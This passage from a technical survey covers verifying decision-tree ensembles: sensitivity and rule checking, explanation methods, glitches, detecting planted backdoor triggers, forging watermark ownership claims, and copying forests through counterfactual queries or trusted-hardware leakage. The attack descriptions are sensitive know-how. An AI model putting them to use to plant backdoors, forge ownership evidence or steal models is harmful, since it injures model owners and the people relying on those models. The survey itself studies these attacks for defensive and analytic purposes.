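If a planted rule stops holding when any of its conditions is dropped, the ensemble must be sensitive to every feature in the rule. Suppose the rule has three conditions. For each one, some input meets the other two but gets a different label, and moving the remaining feature into its range changes that label. At 15 seconds per feature, a user could test all 784 pixels in a little over three hours and exclude those that never affect the label. The test would have to include low-confidence flips, because the ensemble may predict the rule's label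 by only a narrow margin, and including them could change the running time. The test would exclude few pixels if the ensemble is sensitive to most of them.

In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) returned to MILP for the same question. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even when every tree makes a single test, which is consistent with the earlier result that proving a feature irrelevant is hard for additive models. Their improved encoding can still handle ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, which can have about 205,000 leaves, and models with more than two labels.

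The solver also looks only for realistic pairs, close to the training data. This restriction helps a bank check whether its model treats plausible applicants unfairly. It is probably unsuitable for finding backdoors, since attackers often choose triggers that almost never appear in ordinary data.

### How many inputs a feature can affect

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts how many regions of the input space are affected, because a single sensitive pair may be a rare accident. The thresholds divide the space into boxes, and the score is constant within each box. In the paper's example, two features with two thresholds each give nine boxes. A box counts as sensitive if moving the first feature across one threshold can change the score by more than 80. Two of the nine boxes qualify, with scores of −15 and 70.

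The program XCount fixes the sensitive features at one pair of values at a time, prunes the trees to match and counts the boxes for that pair. The same box can appear for several pairs, so XCount keeps a random sample of boxes to estimate the total without counting any box twice. The estimate is within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 and allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. XCount solved 1,552 problems, the best general-purpose counting program solved 721, and a direct method that merges all the trees into one diagram solved 153. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems whose ensembles had more than 400 distinct tests, and some of the digit models had more than 4,000. Counting is therefore still much more limited than searching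 for one pair, as we would expect from the theory.

### Checking stated rules

On Kumar's small earthquake model, the solver found a counterexample to each of four rules within a second. It took 0.19 seconds for the rule described earlier, about distant sites with weak shaking. Kumar also checked this rule on an evenly spaced grid of 1.6 billion inputs, of which about 33 million met the rule's conditions. The grid check took 184 seconds and found no violation, because the violations lie in a strip about five metres wide that falls between the grid points.

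Other checks took much longer. To confirm that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, the solver has to compare two copies of the ensemble, as in a sensitivity query. This took 480 seconds for a version of the model that Kumar had trained to satisfy the rule. Checking the trees one by one took 0.6 seconds in total. That was enough to prove the rule because the training method forces every tree to obey it, and if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum cannot fall either. In an ordinary ensemble, a rise in one tree's output might cancel a fall in another's, so checking trees separately would not settle the question.

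The slowest check that Kumar reports took 1,331 seconds, for an explainable boosting machine with the same four features. This model had one function for each feature and six more functions that each depend on a pair of features. Writing down the pair functions took about 23,400 if-then-else terms, compared with about 2,900 for the single-feature functions.

### What makes a trained ensemble easy or hard

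The number of trees predicts running time poorly. Gurobi solved a boosted model of 1,000 trees in 2016, while Cascioli and colleagues had to limit their forests to 25 trees. A thousand trees of depth 4 have at most 16,000 leaves, and 25 trees of depth 10 can have 25,600, so depth explains at least part of the difference. Depth may also partly explain why solvers do better on boosted models, which usually have shallower trees than forests.

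The number of features doesn't predict running time well either. The Higgs models had at most 33 features but took longer than the digit models, which had 784, both for the exact search near known inputs and for sensitivity. Shallow trees on image data can spread their tests over many pixels, so fewer tests interact. When there are few features, many trees test the same ones at slightly different thresholds, and the solver has to keep the results of all those tests consistent.

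A narrow question can remove most of the ensemble before the search begins. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* gives an example in which asking only about men aged 32 or older makes any branch for people under 23 unreachable. If the remaining problem is still too hard, the program splits the range of one feature in two, at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, and searches each part. Different computers can work on the parts, and the user can stop at any time and keep the answers found so far.

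Local searches benefit most from this pruning because they restrict every feature to a small interval. In the 2025 study, the margin was at most 0.06 on every dataset. A backdoor rule restricts a few features tightly and leaves the rest free, so most of the ensemble remains. Local search times therefore probably underestimate how long it takes to find backdoor rules in the same ensemble.

Running time also depends on whether a counterexample exists. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one, and badly behaved models tend to have many. To prove that there is none, it has to rule out every possibility. This may be why the hardened digit model was so difficult, but hardening does not always slow the solver down. Ahmad and colleagues timed two diabetes models of the same size, and the one with robust training took an average of 3.0 seconds per feature, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary one.

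### Which questions the benchmarks answer

| Benchmark | Find an input | Check a rule | Find an unknown rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest digit with another label, 2016 | yes | yes, if the search finishes | no |
| Small changes on six datasets, 2025 | yes | yes, one local rule per input | no |
| 10,000 searches with reused features | yes | only where the exact full search finishes | no |
| Sensitivity to chosen features | yes, a pair of inputs | yes, that a feature never flips the label | no |
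| Counting sensitive regions | counts them | no | no |
| Earthquake specifications | yes, if a rule fails | yes | no |

Huang and colleagues' trial, described earlier, is the exception. It recovered planted rules, but half of its inputs already contained the trigger.

The time for a single check gives a rough idea of how long an unaided search would take. The 100 trees of Kumar's model contain 2,280 tests. If these are split evenly among the four features and have distinct thresholds, each feature has 571 intervals, and there are about two million ways to choose two features and an interval for each. Any rule with two conditions must cover at least one of these combinations. At 0.2 to 1 second per check, a solver could test them all for one label in 5 to 23 days, and random inputs would refute most of them without a solver. For a three-pixel trigger on digit images, checking the 10^13 candidates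 counted earlier would take more than 300,000 years at one second each.

A better search would use each counterexample to discard many candidates at once, as in the repeated SAT queries described earlier. The most useful figure for a buyer would be the number of rounds this takes on a trained forest with a planted rule, but none of these benchmarks measures it.

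## Rules extracted from ensembles in which nothing was planted

Searching a whole ensemble for an unknown rule can take a very long time, but finding which feature values forced a single prediction is a smaller task. Researchers developed solver-based methods for this smaller task to help people understand ordinary models, such as a forest that screens patients. Other methods try to describe the whole ensemble. Any of these methods might also expose a planted rule, but a backdoor rarely affects predictions, and most of the methods were designed for rules that often do.

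### Dropping one feature at a time

Izza and Marques-Silva use the procedure described earlier to find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features. A program drops an input's features one at a time and puts a feature back if a SAT solver finds that the label can now change. One pass is enough because a feature the program had to put back is still necessary after the program drops more features.

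In the three-tree example from the opening section, the input with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 gets label 1. The program works through it like this:

| Feature dropped | Values still fixed | Can the label become 0? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* = 1, *c* = 0 | yes, if *a* = 0 | keep *a* |
| *b* | *a* = 1, *c* = 0 | yes, if *b* = 0 | keep *b* |
| *c* | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | no | drop *c* |

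The result is "*a* and *b* imply 1", the rule that no single tree contains. For the input with all three features at 1, the rule depends on the order in which features are dropped. Dropping *c* first gives the same rule, but dropping *a* first gives "*b* and *c* imply 1". Both rules hold, but the program reports only one.

Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on 32 datasets with up to 64 features, using forests of 100 trees. On all but three datasets, it took less than a second per prediction on average. A forest with 64 features and ten labels took 2.8 seconds on average and 14.6 at most.

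The rules vary a lot in length. In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) report rules that use an average of 2.1 of the 21 features in a thyroid dataset, but 16.8 of the 41 features in a dataset on the biodegradation of chemicals. A rule with 17 conditions is hard to read and probably covers few other inputs.

They also describe how to find the shortest sufficient reason using contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the label if the user frees them. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each of these sets, or the label could change while the reason's conditions still held. The program picks the fewest features that cover all the sets found so far and checks whether they force the label. If they don't, the program uses the failure to find another set and tries again. When *a*, *b* and *c*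 are all 1, freeing any two features can change the label but freeing one cannot. Covering all three pairs takes two features, so no shorter reason exists.

### MaxSAT for boosted trees

Boosted trees add up leaf values, and translating sums of arbitrary numbers into pure true-or-false logic can produce a very large formula. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every compulsory clause and maximizes the total weight of the optional clauses it satisfies.

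Here the compulsory clauses describe the trees and the fixed feature values, and the weights come from the leaves. The solver finds the largest lead a rival label could have over the predicted one. If that lead is negative, the rival cannot win. The program repeats this for every rival label, and drops a feature only if no rival can win when that feature's value is no longer fixed.

For example, in the earlier version of the three-tree ensemble whose *c* tree has leaves of ±3, the input with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 gets label 0. With only *c* fixed at 0, the score is at most −1, so *c* = 0 is a sufficient reason by itself.

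Ignatiev and colleagues give a similar example with six trees trained on the Iris data. A flower with a petal length of 1.4 scores 0.72 for setosa. If the program fixes only the petal length, versicolor can score at most 0.64 and virginica stays at −0.42. The lowest threshold on petal length is 2.45, so the ensemble follows the rule "if petal length is below 2.45, answer setosa".

The solver can stop once it has determined whether the best lead is negative, and it can reuse some earlier deductions when the program drops the next feature. On 21 datasets, using 50 trees per label with a depth of 3 or 4, the method took 3.2 seconds per prediction on average and about 42 seconds at most. An SMT solver took 16.7 seconds on average and almost 25 minutes at most. Even so, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva acknowledge in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail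 to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous.

The user also has to match the method to the way the forest combines its trees. Izza and Marques-Silva modified scikit-learn, a software library, so that its forests counted votes instead of averaging probabilities. Izza and colleagues have since extended the MaxSAT method to forests with weighted votes, which is how they represent scikit-learn's standard forests.

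### Explaining an input that contains a trigger

If the user has a triggered input, dropping features one at a time can recover the whole trigger. Suppose an attacker has edited a forest so that it labels any image with three particular pixel values as an 8. In the user's triggered image, restoring any one of those pixels to its original value would change the label back.

Every sufficient reason for the 8 must then include all three pixels. If it left one out, the image with that pixel restored would still meet the reason's conditions but get another label. The three pixels are also enough to force the label, because the edited forest obeys the rule on every input. The program therefore ends with exactly these three pixels, whatever order it uses. The same trees need not form the majority every time, as they must for the majoritary-reason algorithm described earlier.

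A rule planted through poisoned training data may have exceptions, and the program would then keep extra features to exclude them. These tests used datasets with at most 64 features, so they also do not show how long a solver would need for a 784-pixel image.

The method cannot find the trigger from a clean image, because a sufficient reason contains only values that the image already has. Explaining every prediction in a clean test set would therefore not reveal the attacker's rule.

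Contrastive explanations are more promising for clean images, since freeing the three trigger pixels allows the solver to set them to the attacker's values. But ordinary forests also have many small sets of features that can change a label. In tests by Izza and colleagues, these sets averaged 1.0 features for a banknote dataset and 4.5 for the biodegradation data. A three-pixel trigger would therefore not stand out on any one image, so the user would have to look for pixel values that change the label on many images.

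A user who already suspects certain features can query the solver directly. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* suggests asking whether some input matching a partial description can receive a given label, especially when nothing in the data matches that description, but the user still has to think of the right description.

### Heuristic rules and their errors

Heuristic methods do not guarantee that a rule always holds. Anchor, a well-known example, tries variations of an input and looks for a short condition under which the label rarely changes. It needs no access to the trees.

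*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares Anchor with a heuristic based on answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and with PyXAI, a program that uses a SAT solver. The table gives the range of averages for random forests across seven datasets, or six for Anchor. A rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that it labels correctly.

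| Method | Conditions per rule | Precision | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer set programming | 3.2–7.9 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.07–0.27 |
| Anchor | 2.0–3.1 | 0.98–1.00 | 4.0–25.6 |
| PyXAI, sufficient reasons | 4.9–38.3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.08–15.7 |

A precision of 0.71 is a serious weakness, since even the false rule "*a* implies 1" in the three-tree example has a precision of 0.75 if all inputs are equally likely. Anchor's rules are much more reliable, but Izza and Marques-Silva found that their exact method was faster on 8,438 of 8,746 predictions, and that Anchor took about 14 times as long on average.

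PyXAI's average precision was 0.99 on two datasets, which is odd because a sufficient reason should have a precision of exactly 1 if precision measures agreement with the forest. Izza and colleagues left PyXAI out of their own comparison because an earlier study had found that it could return incorrect or redundant explanations. Even when a solver's proof is correct, the explanation can be wrong if there is an error in the program that translates the forest and interprets the solver's answer.

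A defender can still use an imperfect rule as a lead. If Anchor finds a suspicious three-pixel condition, a solver can check the rule and either prove it or return a counterexample.

### Summaries of a whole forest

Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, describe OptExplain, a method that summarises an entire forest. It lists every path in every tree, then removes tests that reveal little about the label and paths that end in leaves with mixed labels. It groups the remaining paths by label and keeps those reached by the most training examples. An optimiser sets the cut-offs to balance the summary's length against its fidelity, which is the share of test inputs for which the summary and the forest give the same label.

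A 100-tree forest for predicting diabetes had 11,106 paths with 102,584 conditions. OptExplain reduced it to six rules with one condition each, which gave the same prediction as the forest for 92 of 100 test patients.

The six rules cast weighted votes, so none of them has to hold by itself. For example, a 40-year-old with a glucose level of 125, a body mass index of 30 and a family history score of 0.5 meets all six conditions. The three rules for a negative result have weights of 30, 23 and 21, and the three for a positive result have weights of 30, 22 and 20. The summary therefore predicts a negative result by 74 to 72, even though one of its rules links an age above 27.5 with a positive result.

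Zhang and colleagues compared OptExplain with defragTrees, a statistical method for choosing a small set of rules. They used forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10. The OptExplain results below come from a setting that favours fidelity over brevity.

| Dataset | defragTrees conditions | defragTrees fidelity | OptExplain conditions | OptExplain fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 65.5 | 81.9% | 43.2 | 88.4% |
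| Credit | 8.7 | 85.0% | 9.8 | 94.6% |
| Diabetes | 14.2 | 74.8% | 8.3 | 88.3% |
| German credit | 5.4 | 69.8% | 50.2 | 88.7% |
| Spam email | 82.0 | 91.7% | 40.6 | 92.9% |

On the census data, OptExplain took 1,949 seconds and defragTrees took 5,797, so computing a heuristic summary can take longer than computing exact explanations for several hundred predictions.

An additional step, ProClass, uses MaxSAT to build a profile of each label. From the paths that survive the filters, the solver selects the set of compatible conditions with the greatest total weight. The profile for diabetes includes a glucose level between 173.5 and 175, a body mass index between 32.9 and 33 and an age between 33 and 33.5. For a forest of 100 trees that classifies digits, with a maximum depth of 15, the profiles look like digits when drawn as images.

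The solver ensures that a profile's conditions don't contradict one another, but it does not check that the forest gives the label to every input that meets them. Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2023) call OptExplain a surrogate model in *Extracting optimal explanations for ensemble trees via automated reasoning*, fairly, because it imitates the forest without matching it everywhere.

These summaries are poorly suited to finding backdoors. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a summary that ignores the backdoor loses at most 0.01 percentage points of fidelity. OptExplain also favours paths that many training examples reach, so it would probably discard a leaf that an attacker added for a rare trigger.

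### Rebuilding the forest as one tree

A born-again tree is a single tree that gives the same label as the forest on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes how to build the smallest one. The forest's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the program works on regions made up of these boxes. If a region contains only one label, it becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the program tries splitting it at different thresholds and solves the two smaller regions in the same way. It saves each result for reuse and skips splits that cannot improve the tree.

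The three-tree example becomes a tree with six leaves. It tests *a*, then *b*, and tests *c* only if *a* and *b* differ. A reader can now see the rule "*a* and *b* imply 1" as a single path. The rule "*b* and *c* imply 1" is still spread over two paths, but a program can verify it in one pass through the tree.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of 3. The table gives the average number of leaves. "Shallowest" trees have the smallest possible depth, and the last column shows their size after pruning.

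| Dataset | Original forest | Shallowest tree | Tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit risk | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

Ten trees with eight leaves each have up to about a billion joint paths, so even 2,279 leaves is a large reduction. But these forests were tiny, and Vidal and colleagues had rounded continuous measurements to ten levels, which limits the number of thresholds. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves still took 23 minutes for the breast cancer data, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version took 0.28 seconds on average and also reproduces the forest exactly, but its trees have about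 20% more leaves than necessary.

Pruning removes any split that has no training examples on one side. It reduced average accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree can disagree with the forest wherever there are no training data, which is where an attacker is likely to put a trigger. A user looking for a backdoor would therefore want to examine the parts that pruning removes, although for the breast cancer data that means more than 2,200 leaves, nearly all of them probably harmless. A user who only wants safe predictions might use the pruned tree instead of the forest if the training data contain no triggered examples.

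### Glitches

A solver can also search for strange behaviour without starting from a particular input. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as a small region where the output jumps and then returns as one feature increases. In the paper's example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺ that differ in only one feature, with *x* in the middle. The output at *x* must be either lower or higher than at both ends. Its magnitude is

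$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\;|f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x^+-x^-|}$$

If a model's output falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and rises back to 0.8 while the feature increases by 0.02, the smaller jump is 0.6 and the magnitude is 0.6/0.02 = 30.

Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches are better evidence of a fault than ordinary sensitivity to small changes, since every classifier must change its label somewhere. They examined a published classifier near 2,200 test inputs and found 258 places where a small change to the input altered the label. In 35 of these, the nearby training examples had differing labels, so the change was expected. In 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, and the other 86 had too few nearby examples to tell.

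They also trained a boosted model to predict whether breast tumours are malignant. The predicted risk dropped sharply and rose again over a tiny increase in one measurement of cell shape. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. But Vikriti, a program by Chandra and colleagues, can search most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, with depths of up to 8 and hundreds of features, within about an hour and a half. It can also look for the largest glitch. It found glitches in almost every model the researchers tried.

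Editing a tree can create a glitch too. In the edited Iris tree described earlier, a short-petalled flower is labelled setosa at a petal width of 0.6, versicolor at 0.7 and setosa again at 0.8. A defender could use Vikriti to look for a planted rule without any triggered inputs. The narrow ranges that editing creates would tend to produce large glitches, but the defender would have to work out which glitches were planted, because models with no planted rule also have many.

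An attacker could also avoid this pattern by placing the trigger at the end of a feature's range. If the trigger requires white pixels, the label may change as a pixel approaches full brightness, but it can't then change back because no brighter values exist.

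## Simulated attacks on protected ensembles: forged watermarks and copied trees

An owner who watermarks an ensemble wants to keep the watermark behaviour secret, because a thief who found it could remove it. The owner also has to convince a third party, such as a court, that the behaviour did not arise by chance and that the thief could not produce equally good evidence. Computational hardness might make such evidence difficult to forge, since a thief has to solve a search problem to fake a claim, but it does much less to prevent the theft itself.

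### A watermark in the individual votes

Calzavara and Gera (2024), in *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles*, describe a watermark for random forests. The owner picks a secret string of bits, one per tree, and a secret set of inputs. If 1 stands for an error, every tree with a 1 must misclassify all the secret inputs, and every tree with a 0 must classify them all correctly. With five trees and the string 01001, the votes would look like this:

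| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Secret input with true label 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Secret input with true label 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An owner can make a tree misclassify the secret inputs by giving them wrong labels in its training data, much as an attacker plants a backdoor with altered examples. To settle a dispute, the owner gives the string and the secret inputs to a judge, who runs the suspected model on the inputs and compares each tree's votes with the string.

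Matching a long string is strong evidence. Suppose an unrelated forest has 100 trees that each err independently on 10% of inputs. The probability that its trees match a string with 50 ones on a given input is 0.1^50 × 0.9^50, or about 5 × 10^−53. Real trees tend to make the same mistakes, so the true probability is higher, but an accidental match on a whole set of inputs is still very unlikely.

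In the table, the forest labels both secret inputs correctly and only the split of the votes is unusual, so this watermark is not a planted rule in the sense used so far. A solver that searches for rules about the forest's final label is unlikely to find it.

### Forging a claim of ownership

A thief might respond to an accusation by claiming to be the real owner. To support that claim, the thief would need a different bit string and a set of inputs on which the trees vote as that string requires. The forgery problem is to find one such input, given the forest and the fake string.

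Calzavara and Gera prove that this problem is NP-hard by reusing the idea of turning each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a tree. If the fake string requires every tree to vote "true", a matching input must make every clause true, so finding such an input solves the formula. Swapping the two labels in some of the trees extends the argument to any other string. The earlier proof for voting forests had to add trees that always vote "false", but this one doesn't because the judge looks at every vote, not only the majority.

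The proof assumes that the string is fixed in advance. A thief who could choose any string would pick all zeros, which matches every input that all the trees classify correctly. The judge must therefore require a string with many ones, preferably chosen at random.

Calzavara and Gera tested forgery on trained forests with the Z3 solver. The simulated thief looked for matching inputs close to genuine ones, with a limit on the difference called the distortion. Without this limit, the thief could turn one forged input into endless variants by changing its features slightly within the box of its joint path, because all inputs that follow the same joint path get the same votes.

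On breast-cancer data, the forged set never exceeded 14% of the size of the owner's original set. On ijcnn1, a dataset from a neural-network competition, it reached about 1% of the original size at a distortion of 0.1. At a distortion of 0.3, each fake string took more than four hours of running time. The thief could forge a full-sized set for the MNIST digits, but only at a distortion of 0.7 or more, which made the images so unnatural that a standard model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.62 on them. A judge could therefore expose the forgery by comparing an independent model's accuracy on both parties' inputs.

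The MNIST result is the most reassuring of these because it doesn't depend on the solver being slow. In a lawsuit over a valuable model, a thief could run the solver for much longer than four hours or use a better method. In the sensitivity benchmarks described earlier, changing the encoding made the same solver about ten times faster on some models. A plain SAT solver should also work well for forgery, because the string fixes each tree's vote separately, so the formula needs no counting.

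The owner has a simpler defence that does not rely on hardness. Before releasing the model, the owner can deposit a sealed record of the string and the secret inputs with a notary, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Any evidence a thief forges after the theft would then have a later date.

### What the judge has to assume

The judge must see every tree's vote to check the pattern. Many prediction services return only the final label, so if a thief runs such a service, the judge has no votes to compare with the string. The judge would need a court order for the model, or some other way to make the thief reveal the votes.

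The security analysis also assumes that the thief leaves the model unaltered. This is a strong assumption, because the thief could, for example, shuffle the trees, which would scramble the string without changing any of the forest's predictions. The judge could still notice that some trees err on every secret input and others on none. That would be good evidence, though it is not the check that the owner prepared.

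A thief might also recognise the judge's queries. If about half of the bits are ones, nearly half of the trees disagree with the majority on every secret input. Huang and colleagues' vote score measures such disagreement and would rank those inputs among the most suspicious possible. The thief's service could report unanimous votes whenever the trees are that divided. Some ordinary inputs would trigger the same response, but a customer who only needs the final label would not notice.

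The judge could allow for alterations by accepting an imperfect match, but this would make forgery easier. With 100 trees, only one pattern of votes matches a given string perfectly. If the judge tolerates up to ten mismatches, about 1.9 × 10^13 patterns pass, and the thief needs to produce only one of them for each forged input.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Trigger-Based Watermarking*, find tensions between security goals in watermarks of this general type, which rely on a model behaving abnormally on secret inputs. They define security formally and conclude that many published schemes leave important parameters unspecified or rest on flawed assumptions. In their view, choosing parameters carefully can balance the security goals, so the tensions do not rule out such watermarks.

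### A watermark for boosted trees

Chung, Lao and Zhao (2026), in *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, put the watermark in the boosted ensemble's final labels. Setting each tree's votes separately does not work well in such an ensemble, because changing one tree can disrupt all those that follow. Each secret input carries one bit. To encode a 1, the owner trains the model to give the input a particular wrong label, and to encode a 0, the owner leaves its label alone.

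Boosting programs usually take in new data by adding trees, but a thief could remove a watermark stored in a few extra trees by pruning them. Chung and colleagues therefore update the existing trees, which keeps the number of trees the same. Their program goes through each tree from the top and recalculates the best test at every node with the marked examples included. If the best test has changed, the program regrows that part of the tree. Otherwise, it keeps the test and only adjusts the leaf values.

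They compare four ways of choosing the inputs to mark:

- inputs that the model already gets wrong
- outliers, which lie far from the rest of the data
- inputs at the centres of clusters, with their neighbours added under the correct labels to contain the damage
- inputs that the model gets right with the least confidence

Marking existing errors has little effect on accuracy, but unrelated models often make the same mistakes on difficult inputs, which would weaken the owner's claim. Chung and colleagues therefore assign each such input a wrong label that differs from the model's original one. Accurate models also make too few errors to supply many marks.

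The experiments used six datasets with up to 26 labels and tested watermark rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. At the 10% rate, with marked inputs the model had not seen in training, the low-confidence approach embedded 93% to 95% of the marks on average, while choosing inputs at random embedded 80% to 85%. On one set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 97% at the lowest rate to about 96% at the highest.

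Chung and colleagues then trained the watermarked models further on fresh, correctly labelled data, as a buyer or thief might. The table shows the average share of successfully embedded marks that survived at the highest rate. Each range covers two ways of making the final selection.

| Inputs marked | Marks surviving |
|---|---|
| Cluster centres | 88–92% |
| Low confidence | 84–89% |
| Outliers | 77% |
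| Random | 68–74% |

The averages combine very different results. On three of the datasets, every mark survived whichever method the owner used. On a letter-recognition dataset, only 19% to 24% of the outlier marks survived, compared with 70% to 88% of the low-confidence ones.

Chung and colleagues test only one alteration, further training, and only in a mild form. The fresh data were a fifth of each test set, which ranges from about 10 to about 2,100 examples. A thief with more data might erase more of the marks. Pruning the leaves that clean data rarely reach worked well against one of the backdoors in network traffic. It could be especially effective against outlier marks, because they lie in the regions those leaves cover.

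This watermark also looks much easier to forge than the forest watermark. The evidence is a list of inputs with unexpected labels, and any model that is 97% accurate makes ordinary mistakes that a thief could collect and present as a watermark. The judge could check whether unrelated models make the same mistakes, but the thief could then search for inputs that only this model mislabels. The owner therefore has a strong reason to register the marked inputs before releasing the model.

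### Copying a forest through its explanations

A thief without the model file may be able to copy the model by querying it. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on attacks on single trees, distinguishes copies that match the original's output on every input, those that match it on most inputs, and those that only match its accuracy. Until recently, the only method for copying a tree exactly required the service to reveal which leaf each query reached, and it did not work for forests.

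Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) show in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* how to copy a forest exactly using counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that gets a different label. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant what income would have been enough. Khouna and colleagues point out that transparency rules, including those in the EU's AI Act, encourage companies to offer explanations.

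Khouna and colleagues' method starts with the whole input space as one region. The thief sends the input at the centre of a region and asks the service for the closest input in that region with a different label. Each feature that differs reveals a threshold, and the thief splits the region there. If the service replies that no such input exists, the entire region has one label and becomes a leaf of the copy.

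In the three-tree example from the opening section, the thief might begin with *a*, *b* and *c* all at 0. The service returns label 0 and the counterfactual *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0. The thief divides the space on *a* and *b*, then asks about the region where both are 1. The service reports that no input there has another label, which proves the rule "*a* and *b* imply 1". After nine queries, the thief has a single tree with six leaves that matches the forest everywhere. Listing the eight possible inputs would have been quicker here, but listing every input is impossible when features can take any value.

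Suppose the forest has *s*ᵢ distinct thresholds on feature *i*, and *n* thresholds in total. In the worst case, the thief has to explore every box that the thresholds create, which takes

$$2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1)-1$$

queries for *m* features. Khouna and colleagues compare this with an ideal attacker who already knows the model and only has to verify a copy, and who needs 2*n* + 1 queries in the best case. With two features and one threshold on each, the numbers are 7 and 5. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the space in this way has a better worst-case ratio.

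The ratio can be very large for larger models. For Kumar's earthquake model, with its 2,280 tests again split evenly among the four features, the worst case is about 2 × 10^11 queries, compared with 4,561 for the ideal attacker. By contrast, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that a single counterfactual can reveal all of a linear classifier's parameters under some common distance measures.

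Trained forests were far easier to copy than the worst case suggests. The table gives average results for forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending:

| Trees | Nodes in the forest | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Two older methods, which train a new model on labels and counterfactuals, used 3,000 queries. Their copies agreed with the original on 98% to 100% of test inputs, but the methods don't guarantee agreement on other inputs.

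Khouna and colleagues attribute the small query counts to redundancy, since a large forest may behave like a much smaller tree. The dataset probably matters too. After preparation, it has only five features, three of them binary, so even a huge forest cannot divide the input space into very many regions. These results therefore do not show that an attacker could copy a forest that classifies 784-pixel images with a few hundred queries.

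The thief also needs a service that accepts a range for every feature and is correct whenever it reports that no counterfactual exists. Confirming that none exists amounts to checking a rule, which is coNP-complete for forests. In the experiments, the service used a MILP solver for this. A service that used a quick heuristic could miss a counterfactual, and the thief would then copy a region incorrectly without knowing it.

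Withdrawing the explanations would stop this method, but not copying in general. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that use explanations, 13 of them aimed at copying models. In some of these, the attacker works out explanations from the model's ordinary predictions and so does not need the official ones. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works against every kind of attack.

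### Copying through hardware leakage

Companies that run models on rented computers sometimes place them in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor meant to hide code and data even from the machine's operator. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail for decision trees. An operator who controls the system software can observe side effects of the computation that reveal whether each test sent an input left or right. The operator can then combine these observations with ordinary queries to work out the tests and their thresholds.

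Sander and colleagues tested the reconstruction on ten single trees with between 17 and 469 nodes. The copies reproduced all the predictions checked, after 55 queries for the smallest tree and 20,632 for the largest. An older method that used only the returned predictions achieved this for just one of the ten trees. The researchers also found code that leaks in this way in three publicly available software libraries, though whether it leaks depends on how the developer compiles it.

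Sander and colleagues argue that the leakage would also expose the structure of each tree in a forest, including its features, thresholds and order of tests. The leaf labels would remain hidden because the forest's output combines the trees' contributions. The thief would have to estimate the labels by adjusting guesses until the copy's predictions matched the original's. The researchers expect the errors to be small but have not measured them.

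Even a perfect match would not necessarily recover the original leaves. In a model that adds up its trees' scores, raising every leaf of one tree by 1 and lowering every leaf of another by 1 does not change any prediction. So the thief could have a working copy whose individual trees give different scores from the owner's.

Developers can prevent this leak by writing prediction code that performs the same steps for every input. Hardware changes would also help, but both approaches make predictions slower.

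### Copying a forest without knowing its rules

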